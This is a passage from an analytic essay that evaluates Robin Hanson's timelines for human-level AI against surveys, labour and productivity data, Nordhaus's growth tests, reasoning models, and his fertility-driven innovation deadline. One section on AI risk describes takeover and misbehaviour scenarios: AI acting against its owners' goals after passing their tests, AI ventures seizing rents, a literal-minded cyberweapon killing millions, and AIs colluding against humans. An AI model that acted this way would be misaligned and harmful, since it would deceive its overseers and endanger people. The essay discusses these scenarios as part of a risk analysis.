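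Recent forecasts also treat the growth of inputs as a central assumption. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) combines a model of AI progress with OpenAI's projections of its spending on computing. Allowing for a slowdown in that spending moves the forecast date for AI that can complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. The forecast is mainly an illustration, but unlike Hanson's, it requires the forecaster to state how fast inputs will grow, and the date depends on that assumption.

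### Who answered, and what they measured

Muehlhauser describes Hanson's sample as "people Robin Hanson happened to ask about AI progress" and counts it among the surveys that did not select their participants by any objective criteria. The sample is therefore a poor guide to what AI researchers in general thought. The direction of the bias is unclear, because people who go to a Singularity Summit may be unusually optimistic about AI, while those who stay behind to talk to Hanson may be unusually sympathetic to his doubts. Hanson does publish names, so readers can see who said what, which they can't do with the anonymous 2016 survey.

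Alexander complained that Hanson set aside published surveys of hundreds of researchers in favour of these conversations, but was much less demanding about ems. As far as Alexander could tell, Hanson had not asked a single neuroscientist when brain emulation would be possible, and relied on a few articles by enthusiasts. This is a fair criticism of the book's claim that ems will come first, which depends on comparing the two dates. It has less bearing on whether the AI date is right. *AGI Timelines* defends Hanson's choice as an attempt to get an outside view from experts, and argues that forecasters should welcome both kinds of survey. It nevertheless gives Hanson only about a 15% chance of being basically right about when AI other than ems would arrive.

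The "distance" in the question has no unit, and different people seem to have measured different things. Norvig said that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in 20 years, and that search engines had far surpassed people at finding relevant pages. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) gives him no fraction of his own because his answer was hard to fit into the scheme. Yet going from unusable to usable may be the change that matters most to an economist. Meese studies human vision, so his 5% could refer to how much of it scientists understand rather than how well machines see.

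When the fraction is small, small differences in judgement greatly change the estimated wait. If an expert says 5% and the truth is 3%, the error is only two percentage points, but the wait is almost 650 years instead of 380. If the truth is 7%, the wait is about 265 years. Most of Hanson's respondents chose round numbers such as 5% or 10%, and it is doubtful that anyone could estimate such a vague quantity to within a few percentage points.

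A forecaster must also decide which subfields human-level AI needs. Both Hanson and AI Impacts use the median subfield. *AGI Timelines* says this makes sense if a subfield is a set of tasks, such as vision or language, because a human-level AI has to do most of them. The slow subfields might even matter more than the median. But a subfield can also be a strategy for building AI, such as knowledge representation. If one strategy works well enough to make the others obsolete, their slow progress no longer matters. The post's example is genetic algorithms, which imitate natural selection and were already performing worse than neural networks on large problems.

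Hanson's list mixes the two kinds. His rule about judging fields as people saw them 20 years earlier prevents researchers from redefining success, but it makes the mixing worse by keeping abandoned strategies in the sample. The sample also omits subfields that nobody had thought of 20 years earlier, and AI Impacts notes that some important subfields may not exist yet.

Asking about the whole field would avoid the choice of subfields, but the 2016 answers to that question are odd too. Respondents who judged machine learning as a whole implied a wait of 32 years for human level, 12 years less than those who judged one part of it, even though the whole field should take at least as long as a typical part. AI Impacts had expected the reverse. Hanson could see this as another case of people overlooking obstacles when they think about a large subject in general terms, but a gap of 12 years is far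 too small to explain the 372 years implied by his own survey.

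## Labour-market and productivity data on automation

The researchers Hanson questioned had no way to measure the distance to human-level AI, but economists can at least track jobs, wages and output. If machines were about to do nearly all mental work, they should already be taking over paid tasks faster than before, and the speed-up should be visible in economic statistics.

In *Automation*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson writes that most revolutions grow from "precursor trends" instead of appearing fully formed. *Conversation with Robin Hanson on AI risk and forecasting*, a summary of his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, lists the automation of US jobs among the things he wanted someone to track, as a possible proxy for AI progress.

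### Earlier alarms about automation

Hanson wrote on Overcoming Bias that bursts of anxiety about automation have come roughly every three decades since at least the 1930s. Each time, he says, impressive new demonstrations led many people to expect that machines would soon do all human labour. He later used the same argument against fears about ChatGPT.

Predictions and worries about what automation will do to work have recurred often, though not at regular intervals. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) reprints a 1927 speech in which the US Labor Secretary, James Davis, marvelled at the machinery of the previous six years and asked what it was doing to people. Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about old fears of new technology, describes a *Time* cover story of the 1960s in which an economist expected automation to shorten the working week, as Keynes had in the 1930s.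 In the 1970s the British prime minister, James Callaghan, asked a think tank how computers would affect employment, and in the 1980s the *New York Times* published "A Robot Is After Your Job". In *Narratives about Technology-Induced Job Degradation Then and Now*, the economist Robert Shiller traces such worries back over much of the last two centuries.

Hanson was caught up in the alarm of the 1980s himself. In *This Time Isn't Different*, he recalls leaving a physics doctorate in about 1983, after reading two articles, to work on AI at Lockheed. By 1986 he had written a fable in which a prospector finds gold in the hills and the king pays experts to look for more. They drive their bulldozers to a field that is easy to reach. After years of failure, the king cuts off the money, although there really is gold in the hills.

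By the 2010s people were again saying that this time was different, because hardware was cheaper, algorithms were better and data were more plentiful. Hanson answered that the same had been true in most earlier booms. He reviewed Martin Ford's *Rise of the Robots* in *Reason*. Ford's first reason for alarm was a 2013 estimate by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation. Hanson saw no reason to expect changes outside the range of past experience, since workers had always found new jobs.

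The false alarms about automation in the 1930s, 1960s and 1980s are a good reason to distrust a new one, but they are little evidence of how far off human-level AI is. If machines do eventually take over most work, these false alarms will still have come first. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of success on the next attempt as (successes + 1) / (attempts + 2), which gives a 1/5 chance that a fourth alarm is true. The rule is crude and ignores everything else known about AI, but three false alarms alone can't justify putting the chance much lower.

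### Fast machines and slow displacement

Hanson explains the slow pace of automation by supposing that each job has a threshold, the level of ability a machine needs to displace the people who do it. If machine ability grows exponentially and the thresholds are spread evenly over many orders of magnitude, machines displace people at a slow, steady rate.

For example, suppose the thresholds cover 20 orders of magnitude and machines become ten times better every decade. Machines then pass the thresholds for another 5% of jobs each decade. After 30 years, they are a thousand times better but have displaced only 15% of workers.

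This would explain why rapid progress in computing has had only modest effects on employment. But the forecast depends on thresholds that machines haven't reached yet, and these can't be inferred from past displacement. If half of all jobs have thresholds within a factor of ten of each other, machines will displace half the workforce in one decade, perhaps after a century of displacing 5% a decade. Such a cluster is more likely if one system can learn many kinds of work, as language models seem able to.

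Hanson also set a high bar for calling a change unusual. He argued in the Overcoming Bias post *This AI Boom Will Also Bust* that even if self-driving vehicles displaced most drivers within a few decades, this would be within the historical range. The change would be clearly outside that range only if machines also displaced workers in ten more jobs of that size over the same period. Even that would be less than half of all jobs in two decades.

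### Scholl and Hanson's job data

Keller Scholl, then at the Pardee RAND Graduate School, and Hanson looked for a change of this kind across the US job market in *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (2019). They used 1,505 expert reports on how automated jobs were, covering 832 kinds of job from 1999 to 2019. The reports came from O*NET, a US government database that describes occupations by features such as skills, tools and working conditions. *Economics Letters* published a much shorter version of the paper in 2020.

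They reasoned that a revolution driven by a new technology should change how much automation there is, how fast it increases, or which kinds of job it affects. To test the last, they measured how well facts about a job predict its reported level of automation. The usual measure of predictive fit is R², the share of the variation that the predictors account for.

Pay, employment and two published ratings of which jobs were vulnerable to automation together predicted automation with an R² of about 0.15. The 25 most useful O*NET features had an R² of about 0.55, and adding the first group to them improved the prediction little. The strongest single predictor was whether the speed of equipment sets the pace of the work. Another predictor was the importance of repeating the same tasks. Both describe work suited to conveyor belts and other traditional machinery. The best predictors did not change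 in twenty years, and they probably would have changed if deep learning had begun to automate different kinds of work on a large scale.

Scholl and Hanson also found no significant change in the average level of automation. This result is weaker, because the experts' standards may have drifted. An office that seemed highly automated in 1999 might have seemed ordinary in 2019. Jobs had become more suitable for automation, enough to predict a rise of about a third of a standard deviation, but the experts reported no such rise. Scholl and Hanson admit that if standards did drift, automation may have increased greatly. Drift matters less for the finding about predictors, because if all the experts raised their standards together, they would still rate the same jobs as the most automated.

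Changes in automation did not predict changes in pay or employment. Only one of the six statistical terms that might have shown an effect was significant, and it linked more automation to higher employment. The paper concludes that workers have "little to fear" if an automation revolution does come, but this goes well beyond the data, which don't include such a revolution. Automating part of a job can make the worker more productive and more valuable, which automating all of it can't do. An average can also hide opposite effects, since automation may raise pay in a job when it removes the easy tasks and lower it when it removes the tasks that need expertise.

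Aaronson and Phelan (2020), in *The Evolution of Technological Substitution in Low-Wage Labor Markets*, studied a narrower group of workers. They looked at what happened after increases in the minimum wage, which give employers more reason to replace low-paid workers with machines where they can. They found that automation of low-wage work accelerated in the same period, after the financial crisis, and spread to more kinds of job. They also found that it reduced employment in routine mental and manual work, while demand for work with other people increased.

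The two studies can both be right. In his Overcoming Bias post *No Recent Automation Revolution*, Hanson allowed for effects in narrow categories, such as jobs that use robots, and claimed only that none were visible for automation as a whole. Faster automation of low-wage routine work is poor evidence that human-level AI is near, because much simpler machines can do that work.

In May 2025 Hanson added a note to the same post, saying Scholl had told him that five more years of data didn't change the results much. But the experts had supplied only about 75 reports a year between 1999 and 2019, fewer than two per job over the whole period. At that rate, the first two years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would produce about 150 reports for 832 jobs. Most jobs would still have a rating from before language models were in wide use, so the update is a very weak test of those models'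 effect.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist and Nobel laureate, defined the Singularity in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017) as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year, and asked which economy-wide trends should appear on the way there. He circulated a first version in 2015 and published the final one in 2021.

Better computers don't necessarily speed up growth, because people need physical goods such as food, and most production still needs labour, energy and materials. The effect on growth depends on how easily information can replace these inputs. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how far producers switch from one input to another when their relative price changes.

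In Nordhaus's model, output Y depends on capital K, labour L and the productivity of capital A, which rises steadily as computers improve. If g stands for a growth rate, then

g(Y) = α[g(A) + g(K)] + (1 − α)g(L)

Here α is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%. In competitive markets, it equals the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital.

If the elasticity of substitution is below one, α shrinks towards zero as computers improve. Growth then depends on labour, and further progress in computing eventually makes no difference. If the elasticity is exactly one, α is constant and growth settles at a steady rate. If it is above one, α rises towards one, and the formula becomes

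g(Y) = h − δ + s(Y/K)

where h is the yearly improvement in capital's productivity, δ is the rate at which capital wears out and s is the fraction of output that people invest. At this stage capital produces almost everything, so output per unit of capital, Y/K, also rises at the rate h. The growth rate itself therefore keeps increasing.

Nordhaus ran an example with constant labour, an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improved by 10% a year. Growth was unremarkable until it went "off the charts" after about 70 years. Workers received a tiny share of income by then, but their wages were growing by 200% a year in year 80 because total income had become so large.

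He also considered whether consumers might shift their spending towards the goods whose production is improving fastest. US data on 89 kinds of consumption since 1929 suggest a slight shift in the opposite direction, enough to reduce growth by about 0.1% a year. Even a strong shift towards fast-improving goods would not produce unlimited growth, so his main tests concern production.

| What should happen before a Singularity | Result | Evidence in 2017 |
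|---|---|---|
| Capital substitutes easily for labour (elasticity above one) | Ambiguous | Estimates are close to one |
| Productivity growth speeds up | Negative | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 |
| Capital's share of income rises | Positive | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | Negative | The overall ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 |
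| Information makes up more of the capital stock | Positive | Software and other intellectual property grew, but computers' share fell |
| Hidden productivity gains appear outside information technology | Negative | No broad acceleration |

In Nordhaus's example, growth passes 20% a year when capital receives about 80% of income. Extending the recent rise in capital's share puts that point at 2100, plus or minus 20 years. (His summary table gives "100 years" from 2017, which seems to be the same estimate, rounded.) The growing share of information in the capital stock implies that the point is more than a century away.

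Hanson reported the 2015 version of Nordhaus's paper in *Failed Singularity Model* on Overcoming Bias, counting four of the six predictions as rejected. He called the paper a good standard for future work and fairly asked whether anyone could find a simple singularity model that fitted the data better. The failure of one model doesn't rule out the others, and Nordhaus's model doesn't include a sudden change in what computers can do.

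The tests' main weakness as a guide to human-level AI is that they use an elasticity estimated from past machines, most of which needed people to operate them. Nordhaus himself explains why AI could be different. If an aircraft needs one pilot instead of two, output per pilot doubles, but if it needs none, output per pilot becomes infinite. An AI able to do whole jobs could therefore raise the elasticity well above one soon after it arrived, whatever the estimate was the year before. Nordhaus sees no reason for the elasticity to stay constant, and thinks it may already have increased.

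### The tests in 2026

US productivity growth has recovered since Nordhaus wrote. According to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), output per hour outside farming has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. After almost seven years of faster growth, output per hour is nearly 5% higher than it would have been at the old rate.

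The increase in productivity growth does not appear to be continuing. Parkiet, a Polish financial newspaper, gives revised growth rates of 3.2% for 2024 and 2.3% for 2025. Growth in the year to the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1%, though AI improved greatly over those years. The headline rate of 3.6% for that quarter is an annualised three-month change, and Haver Analytics' *Revised Productivity* warns that such figures often swing widely. Longer-term estimates are also subject to revision. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of annual growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%, after finding that people had worked fewer hours than it thought.

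The result of Nordhaus's productivity test should therefore change from negative to ambiguous. Productivity has grown faster than in the 2010s, but the figures begin three years before ChatGPT, and Nordhaus warned that productivity growth can speed up for reasons unrelated to AI. His chart used total factor productivity, while these figures measure output per hour, which also rises when companies buy more equipment.

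Capital's share of income has risen further. Labour received 53.0% of non-farm output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Nordhaus counted everything that doesn't go to labour as capital's share, which would make it about 47%. *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026), an article on the progressive news site Common Dreams that draws on the *Wall Street Journal*, puts pay and benefits at 49.6% of income in the whole economy, including farms, housing and government.

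At Nordhaus's rate of 0.47 points a year, the share would rise from 47% to 80% by about 2096. His trend implies a share of roughly 40% in 2015. If that is right, the share has since risen by about 0.6 points a year, and at that pace it would reach 80% in the late 2070s. The new figures might therefore bring his date forward by two decades, but they are not evidence that 20% growth is close.

The figures also do not show that AI caused the fall in labour's share. That share began to fall after about 1970 and fell faster in the 2000s, long before language models. Common Dreams also mentions weaker unions, globalisation, corporate consolidation and tax policy. Nordhaus thought some of the earlier rise in capital's share might come from housing or measurement errors.

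The boom in AI investment has probably strengthened the test based on information's share of the capital stock, and may have reversed the decline in computers' share. It could also raise the ratio of capital to output. But heavy spending on data centres reflects what companies expect from AI, and they could be wrong. A rise in these two measures would mean more if productivity outside the technology industry also rose.

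### How much the data can show about arrival dates

Companies need time to use a new technology well because they have to reorganise work, train people, buy other equipment and sometimes wait for the law to change. This took decades with steam and electricity. If AI spreads as slowly, labour-market and productivity data might look ordinary until human-level AI arrives, and for some time afterwards.

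The more slowly the economy reacts to AI, the less ordinary economic data should count against human-level AI being near. Suppose someone gives human-level AI a 30% chance of arriving within ten years, and thinks there is a 95% chance that the data would look ordinary today if it is further off than that. If the economy reacts at once, the chance of ordinary data when human-level AI is near might be only 10%, and seeing such data should lower her estimate to about 4%. If the economy reacts slowly, that chance might be 70%, and her estimate should fall only to 24%. These numbers are invented, but the second case seems closer to what happened with earlier technologies.

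Hanson's own forecasts also weaken his argument from precursor trends. In his example of a growth mode that first becomes noticeable in 2041, the productivity figures for 2039 would have looked ordinary. Employment figures would not show how close engineers were to building an em.

AI research is the work most likely to bring human-level AI soon, but it employs so few people that it barely shows up in national figures. If AI took over most of this research at a handful of companies, average automation across 832 kinds of job would hardly change, and neither would national productivity until the resulting systems were on sale.

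Economists can reply that most people really want to know when AI will have a lasting effect on the economy. An AI that does well on tests but cannot do a job will not change wages or living standards, and test results have misled people before. On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Hanson argued that chess and routine benchmarks are poor predictors of how AI will perform in the economy. He also contrasted the exponential growth of computing power with the steady growth of automation.

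The 1965 forecasts of Herbert Simon, a computer scientist and economist, support the economists' case. He believed that computers would be able to do anything a person can do "in our time" but would not greatly speed up productivity growth. Nordhaus points out that the two claims conflict, because machines that could do everything would make productivity soar. Sixty years later, Simon's productivity forecast has held up much better than his forecast about computers. Someone in 1965 who had ignored the computer demonstrations and extended the economic trend would have been roughly right for decades.

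The reply is convincing as a forecast of wages or growth, but it doesn't address when human-level AI will arrive. Nordhaus's date is for an economy that grows by 20% a year. Human-level AI would have to arrive before that, and then companies would have to build enough computers to run it and find ways to use it. Even if he is right about 2100, AI could match people at nearly all mental tasks decades earlier.

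## Judging the systems themselves: Hanson's replies to language models

Economic statistics may take years to reflect a new kind of AI, but people can examine a language model as soon as its maker releases it. In April 2022 Google announced PaLM, a very large model for its time. It had 540 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and Google had trained it on 780 billion words and word fragments. PaLM did well on a wide range of small language tasks, even compared with people. Hanson found this impressive but thought the model still basically "babbles", and he described what would impress him more.

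### The inner-monologue test

Hanson's complaint is based on his view that language is for what he calls thinking together. Someone says a few words, and the listener revises their picture of the speaker and the world, then looks for words that will lead the speaker to similar conclusions.

People also judge each other's ability to think by small tasks, such as answering a question. Teachers know that this works badly when someone has practised for the test. PaLM had been trained on small language tasks, so Hanson took its scores as weak evidence that it could think as well as anyone.

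He doubted that more parameters and data would solve the problem. He suggested giving a model the task of "useful inner monologue". The model would talk to itself indefinitely and keep updating its representations from what it had said so that it improved at other useful tasks, though he did not know how to arrange this.

Hanson wrote that he would "sit up and take notice" when broadly able language systems improved mainly through such monologues, or through thinking together on useful tasks. If the resulting abilities also worked across a wide range of topics, he would see the system as closer to artificial general intelligence. He did not expect to see "that" for a long time, probably meaning the wide-ranging system, though he may have meant both developments.

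One reader warned Hanson against tying his judgement to a method, since even experts have a terrible record of predicting which methods AI will need. Hanson answered that he had not called this the only thing that would excite him. Another reader said that it would be easy to get PaLM to talk to itself, but that it could learn from this only if it had an objective such as winning a game. PaLM's only objective was to continue a text realistically.

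### How reasoning models learn

Reasoning models avoid this obstacle by working on problems whose answers a computer can check. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, the first were OpenAI's o1 and o3, released in late 2024 and early 2025.

Reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards, starts with a language model that has already learned to predict text. The model receives a problem, such as a sum with a known answer or a program that must pass certain tests. It writes out a long chain of thought and then an answer. It repeats this many times for the same problem, and the attempts differ because it chooses its words partly at random. An automatic checker marks each answer, and the training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.

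In one common version, the size of each adjustment depends on

advantage = score of this attempt − average score of all attempts

Suppose the model tries a problem 16 times and succeeds four times, scoring 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The average is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. It therefore learns most from problems it can solve only some of the time.

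Nobody has to grade the individual steps. If going back to check a result tends to produce right answers, the model will do it more often. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained an early version of its R1 model almost entirely this way. During training, the model's score on a mathematics competition more than quadrupled, and its chains of thought grew much longer.

### Whether reasoning models pass

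This is close to what Hanson asked for. A system with broad language abilities talks to itself, and training uses these monologues to improve it at useful tasks. It arrived about two and a half years after he wrote. It used a kind of aim that his reader had thought was missing.

Hanson's test concerned where the main improvements came from, and in mathematics and programming since late 2024, a large part of them has come from reinforcement learning on chains of thought. This holds even if, as someone could object, reinforcement learning merely brings out abilities the model had already picked up from text. It does depend on those abilities, because a model that never solved a problem would never earn a reward.

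Reasoning models match his original proposal less completely. He imagined a model that updates itself continually, but a reasoning model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. A mathematician who spends a week on a hard problem will probably be better at the next one, while a model that does the same may start the next problem exactly as it started the last, unless someone saves its notes and gives them back.

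*A Bear Case*, a sceptical essay on AI progress, questions whether the monologues are good thinking. It argues that language models seem clever largely because people pick out the sensible interpretations of their output. Without that help, it claims, the models choose the obviously right idea no more often than chance, and it cites R1's chains of thought as an example. This is much like Hanson's complaint about babbling. The criticism may be fair for brainstorming and philosophy, which the essay mentions, but it doesn't fit checked work such as programming well, because a generous interpretation can't make a program pass its tests.

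Hanson's condition about a wide range of topics is harder to settle. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* expects especially fast progress on software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. By the end of 2026, it expects AI to complete such tasks with 50% reliability when they would take a person years or decades, and with 90% reliability when they would take hours or days. Training that relies on automatic checkers would produce this kind of uneven progress across tasks.

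So reasoning models pass the part of the test that was meant to get Hanson's attention. Whether they pass the part about general intelligence depends on how much they improve at work that a program can't grade. His most recent comment on language models seems to be in Info-Tech Research Group's *Robin Hanson*, an interview from about 2026. His remark there that there is still "a vast space of what they could become" neither applies the old test nor replaces it.

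### A median of 2150

Hanson gave his clearest date for human-level AI while the text generator GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were still in the news. A magazine had asked several people to name the year by which there was a 50% chance of a machine that matches or exceeds most humans in every intellectual domain. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, Hanson answered roughly 2150. He had "wide uncertainty" about the date, but was pretty sure such a machine would not arrive within thirty years and said he would happily bet on it.

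The date is earlier than his estimate of two to four centuries for AI that people program, probably because it also covers brain emulation. He guessed that an emulation was a bit more likely than a language model to reach human level first.

If the chance of arrival were the same every year, a median about 128 years away would mean a 0.54% chance each year and a 15% chance within thirty years. That is only just compatible with being "pretty sure". To be 95% sure, he would have to think the yearly chance is lower at first and rises later.

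Hanson's first reason was that people judge distances in AI badly because introspection hides most of their minds' complexity, which makes their minds feel simple. He counted his own move into AI research in 1983 as an example. His second reason was that the world spends far more on human workers than on machines, far more on machines than on computers, and far more on computers than on AI. He thought the time to worry would come when AI's share of that spending was high, and so far it had been very low and had risen very slowly.

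The second argument depends on the growth rate. Suppose AI earns 0.1% of world income. If that share grows by 5% a year, it takes about 127 years to reach half of all income, which happens to fit Hanson's date well. If it doubles every year, it takes about nine years. In both cases the share would be tiny for most of that time, so a low share is weak evidence about the date unless its growth also stays slow. The share could also stay low until just before human-level AI if companies need years to put AI to work.

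Hanson expected a huge change once human-level AI was as cheap to hire as a person. A typical factory produces as much value in a few months as it cost to build, so the economy could double every few months if factories could make everything they need. At present they can't make workers, who take decades to double in number. AI workers would remove this limit, and he thought the world would then change more in five years than it had in the previous three hundred.

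### Danger as a separate matter

By March 2023, ChatGPT had convinced many people that systems like it might soon kill everyone. Hanson restated his position on AI risk that month. His only forecast was that the economy would probably enter a new growth mode sometime in the next few centuries, after a transition lasting about a decade, and that AI was the most likely cause. Most of his reply was about danger, and most of it would apply equally well if AI arrived in ten years.

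Hanson started from ordinary organisations, where managers, politicians and generals often use their positions to take something extra for themselves, which economists call a rent. Competition keeps these rents tolerable. AI-run ventures might be harder for people to control, because the AIs would be faster, more capable and culturally more distant. But he thought people could still grow rich if rents became two or four times as high. Some ventures would suffer the equivalent of a coup, but each would be only a small part of the economy.

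For FOOM to cause extinction, much more has to go wrong. A small project has to find one extremely powerful innovation and keep others from using it. Its AI has to become better than everyone at almost everything, manage its own enormous growth, and act on plans of its own. The AI's behaviour has to end up almost completely unrelated to its owners' goals, even though it passed their tests beforehand. In a later essay, Hanson put the chance of all this at much less than one percent. He argued that very lumpy advances, broadly useful advances and powerful secrets are each rare, so a combination of all three should be rarer still.

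A reader replied that the first two features tend to go together, since a general ability to improve oneself would also cause sudden progress. If each of the three features occurs one time in ten, independently of the others, all three occur together one time in a thousand, but this rises to one in a hundred if every very large advance is also a broad one. Hanson's full scenario has more conditions than these three, so his estimate could still be right, but he can't reach it by multiplying the features' probabilities as if they were independent.

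Another reader thought Hanson treated AIs either as tools under their owners' control or as full agents, when the most dangerous ones might be in between. Suppose a government in a crisis orders an AI cyberweapon to reduce an enemy's ability to do harm. The AI obeys literally, shuts down transport, dams and power plants, and kills millions. The enemy then releases its own. This scenario requires neither FOOM nor human-level AI, so doubts about either don't rule it out.

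Hanson also pointed out that chatbots were especially unlike the feared AI, because they were not self-improving agents with hidden intentions. That was a reasonable description of ChatGPT in early 2023, but it is less reassuring about systems that companies train to pursue long tasks on their own. He expected the transition to take about a decade and engineers to notice any problem during it. But he based that estimate on the same few historical transitions as his growth forecast, so it is no more reliable than the forecast.

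Hanson soon added a note about the claim that models like ChatGPT would reach human performance with enough data and hardware. He didn't dispute the claim there, but replied that human performance would not be enough for FOOM, because the system would also need great skill at designing and testing new architectures, and even that might not be sufficient. So language models could reach human level a century earlier than he expected, and Yudkowsky could still be wrong about a sudden takeover.

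Although Hanson doubts FOOM, he predicts that artificial life will eventually take over the Earth and probably won't be very similar to us, as Hanania reports in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*. In the Info-Tech interview, Hanson calls AIs our descendants and says people wrongly picture them as an alien fleet. He argues that evolution has made people suspicious of rivals who live alongside them but indulgent towards their children, even when the children turn out very different.

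He also explains why AIs might leave human property alone. Workers could kill retired people and take their savings, but anyone who joined in would have to worry about being the next victim. If AIs share law, finance and government with people, they would have the same reason for restraint. Hanson accepts that this protection would be weaker if AIs had separate institutions. It would also be weaker if AIs could agree on a rule that allowed attacks only on humans, which seems easier than agreeing on an arbitrary group of AIs to target.

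### Insurance against sudden job loss

One of Hanson's proposals is meant to avoid the argument over dates. In *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance*, he observes that most people own little besides their ability to earn a wage, and suggests a way for them to insure it.

The plan needs a clearly defined event; his example is a fall in labour-force participation from over 35% to under 10% in less than ten years, before a set date. A seller takes a share in a worldwide fund of stocks, bonds or property and splits it into two tickets. One becomes the share if the event happens by the date, and the other does if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay, so together they are worth the same as the share, and splitting it creates no risk.

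Workers buy the first kind of ticket. Investors buy the second, and if the event never happens, they earn more than they would from the ordinary fund. As the date approaches, workers switch to tickets with later dates. If mass job loss begins to look likely, the workers' tickets rise in price, and workers who lose their jobs early can sell them.

Hanson says the plan makes sense whether the danger is near or remote, because a smaller risk makes the insurance cheaper. He estimates that covering a $30,000 wage against a 1% yearly risk would cost about $300 a year. But at a fair price, that buys a single payment of $30,000, or one year's wages. Someone who will never work again needs far more, unless the payment then grows very quickly. Hanson expects an AI economy to grow that fast, but workers would be depending on that growth.

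The definition also leaves gaps, since the tickets might never pay if participation fell just as far over 25 years. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that mass unemployment could damage society in ways that also hurt the insured. Hanson answered that the damage would be smaller if more people had insurance.

He also hoped that the ticket prices would show the probability of the event by each date, but they would do so only roughly. Suppose the chance is 1%, but investors expect the fund to be worth ten times as much if the event happens as if it doesn't. If investors are indifferent to risk, the workers' ticket should cost about 9% of the share's price. Reading that as a probability would overstate the chance ninefold. The prices would in any case track job losses, which could come long after human-level AI.

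### A deadline set by falling fertility

Hanson's largest change of mind since 2020 is that he now expects innovation to stop for several centuries, quite possibly before anyone builds human-level AI. This change has little to do with language models.

In *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, he describes two forces that have roughly balanced, so growth has been fairly steady outside a few great jumps. People find the easiest and most valuable innovations first, which makes later ones harder to find. But a richer world that knows more can search better. If population falls and the economy shrinks with it, this second force becomes much weaker.

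*How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* estimates how much progress would still come first. Hanson assumes that innovation is proportional to the size of the world economy, and that the economy grows for another thirty years and then suddenly starts to shrink. Let D be the doubling time of a growing economy and H the halving time of a shrinking one. Two economies start at the same size. Over an infinite future, the shrinking one produces a finite total of H / ln 2 times its starting yearly output. After T years, the growing one has produced

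(D / ln 2) × (2^(T/D) − 1)

times that output. The two totals are equal when

T = D × log₂(1 + H/D)

T is therefore the innovation left after the peak, measured in years of steady growth. Hanson sets D at 23.9 years, the average since 1980, and adds the thirty years before the peak. His arithmetic implies that he was writing in late 2023.

| Births per woman | Population halves every | Innovation still to come | Equivalent date with steady growth |
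|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 30 years | 58 years' worth | about 2082 |
| 1.48 | 60 years | 73 years' worth | 2097 |
| About 1.77 | 120 years | 92 years' worth | about 2116 |

(Hanson gives 1.68 births for the bottom row. The other two rows assume that a stable population needs 2.1 births per woman, and on that assumption 1.68 would halve the population in about 93 years.)

He concluded that it would be "quite a challenge" to reach human-level AI by this deadline, and that policies to slow AI would make it harder. He discussed the same 60 to 90 years on The Cognitive Revolution, and the possibility that a smaller economy would lose technologies that are profitable only at a large scale. Advanced computer chips are an obvious candidate.

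The deadline makes Hanson's old date of 2150 much later in practice. At the end of 2023, that date was about 126 years away, but even the bottom row gives only 92 years' worth of innovation before the pause. If human-level AI needs 126, people will not finish it until after the population recovers. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, Hanson says that his default picture of the future used to be a rapidly growing, integrated world. He now expects a decline that starts in about forty years and lasts several centuries, until insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, repopulate the world. He calls human-level AI before then an "off chance".

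However, the argument assumes that AI is far away and concludes only that it will take even longer. The central dates in the recent expert surveys are 2042 and 2050, before Hanson expects the economy to start shrinking. If those dates are right, machines can replace the missing workers and the pause never begins, as he acknowledges.

He also assumes that innovation in every field follows the size of the whole economy, but AI has not. The computing used to train language models grew about ten-million-fold in ten years, while an economy that doubles every 24 years grows by only a third in that time. A shrinking world could still spend more on AI for a long time by spending less on other things, and it might have a strong reason to, since workers would be scarce and expensive. AI that falls short of human level could also do some of the missing research.

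One of Hanson's readers argued that innovation made population growth possible, rather than the reverse, and that better institutions might produce more innovation even with a tenth of today's population. That is speculative, and Hanson thinks firms and governments have long tried to promote local innovation without much success. But his model assumes that nobody can do much to change the output of each research dollar, and if that assumption is wrong, the deadline could easily move by decades.

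### Hanson's position by 2026

The fertility argument led Hanson into a larger project. In Ivan's *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, an interview transcribed with Google's Gemini 3.0, Hanson says he looked for the causes of falling fertility and found half a dozen cultural trends that all pushed the same way. He then asked why harmful customs were no longer dying out. In 1700 the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and one that adopted a bad custom would soon lose out to its neighbours. Nations have since absorbed the villages, and a single international elite increasingly shares the same values. A mistake can now spread everywhere, leaving few healthy cultures to replace the ones that adopt it.

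*Considerations on Cultural Drift* describes how Hanson, who had always seen the future as "vast and bright", grew steadily bleaker in his writing. He told Info-Tech that he had come to fear, and maybe even expect, that the future in his 2016 book "will be put off for longer than I had hoped". He thinks it will still happen eventually, and he still sees a "substantial chance" that brain emulation will be the first human-level AI, though he says this is not obvious.

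Hanson does not seem to have given a newer median date than 2150. When Info-Tech's interviewer asked him how technology would develop over the next ten to twenty years, he said he was more interested in the long run than in the latest press releases. He also said that reliable change mattered more to him than faster change.

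## Growth models and market prices: economists' arguments since 2020

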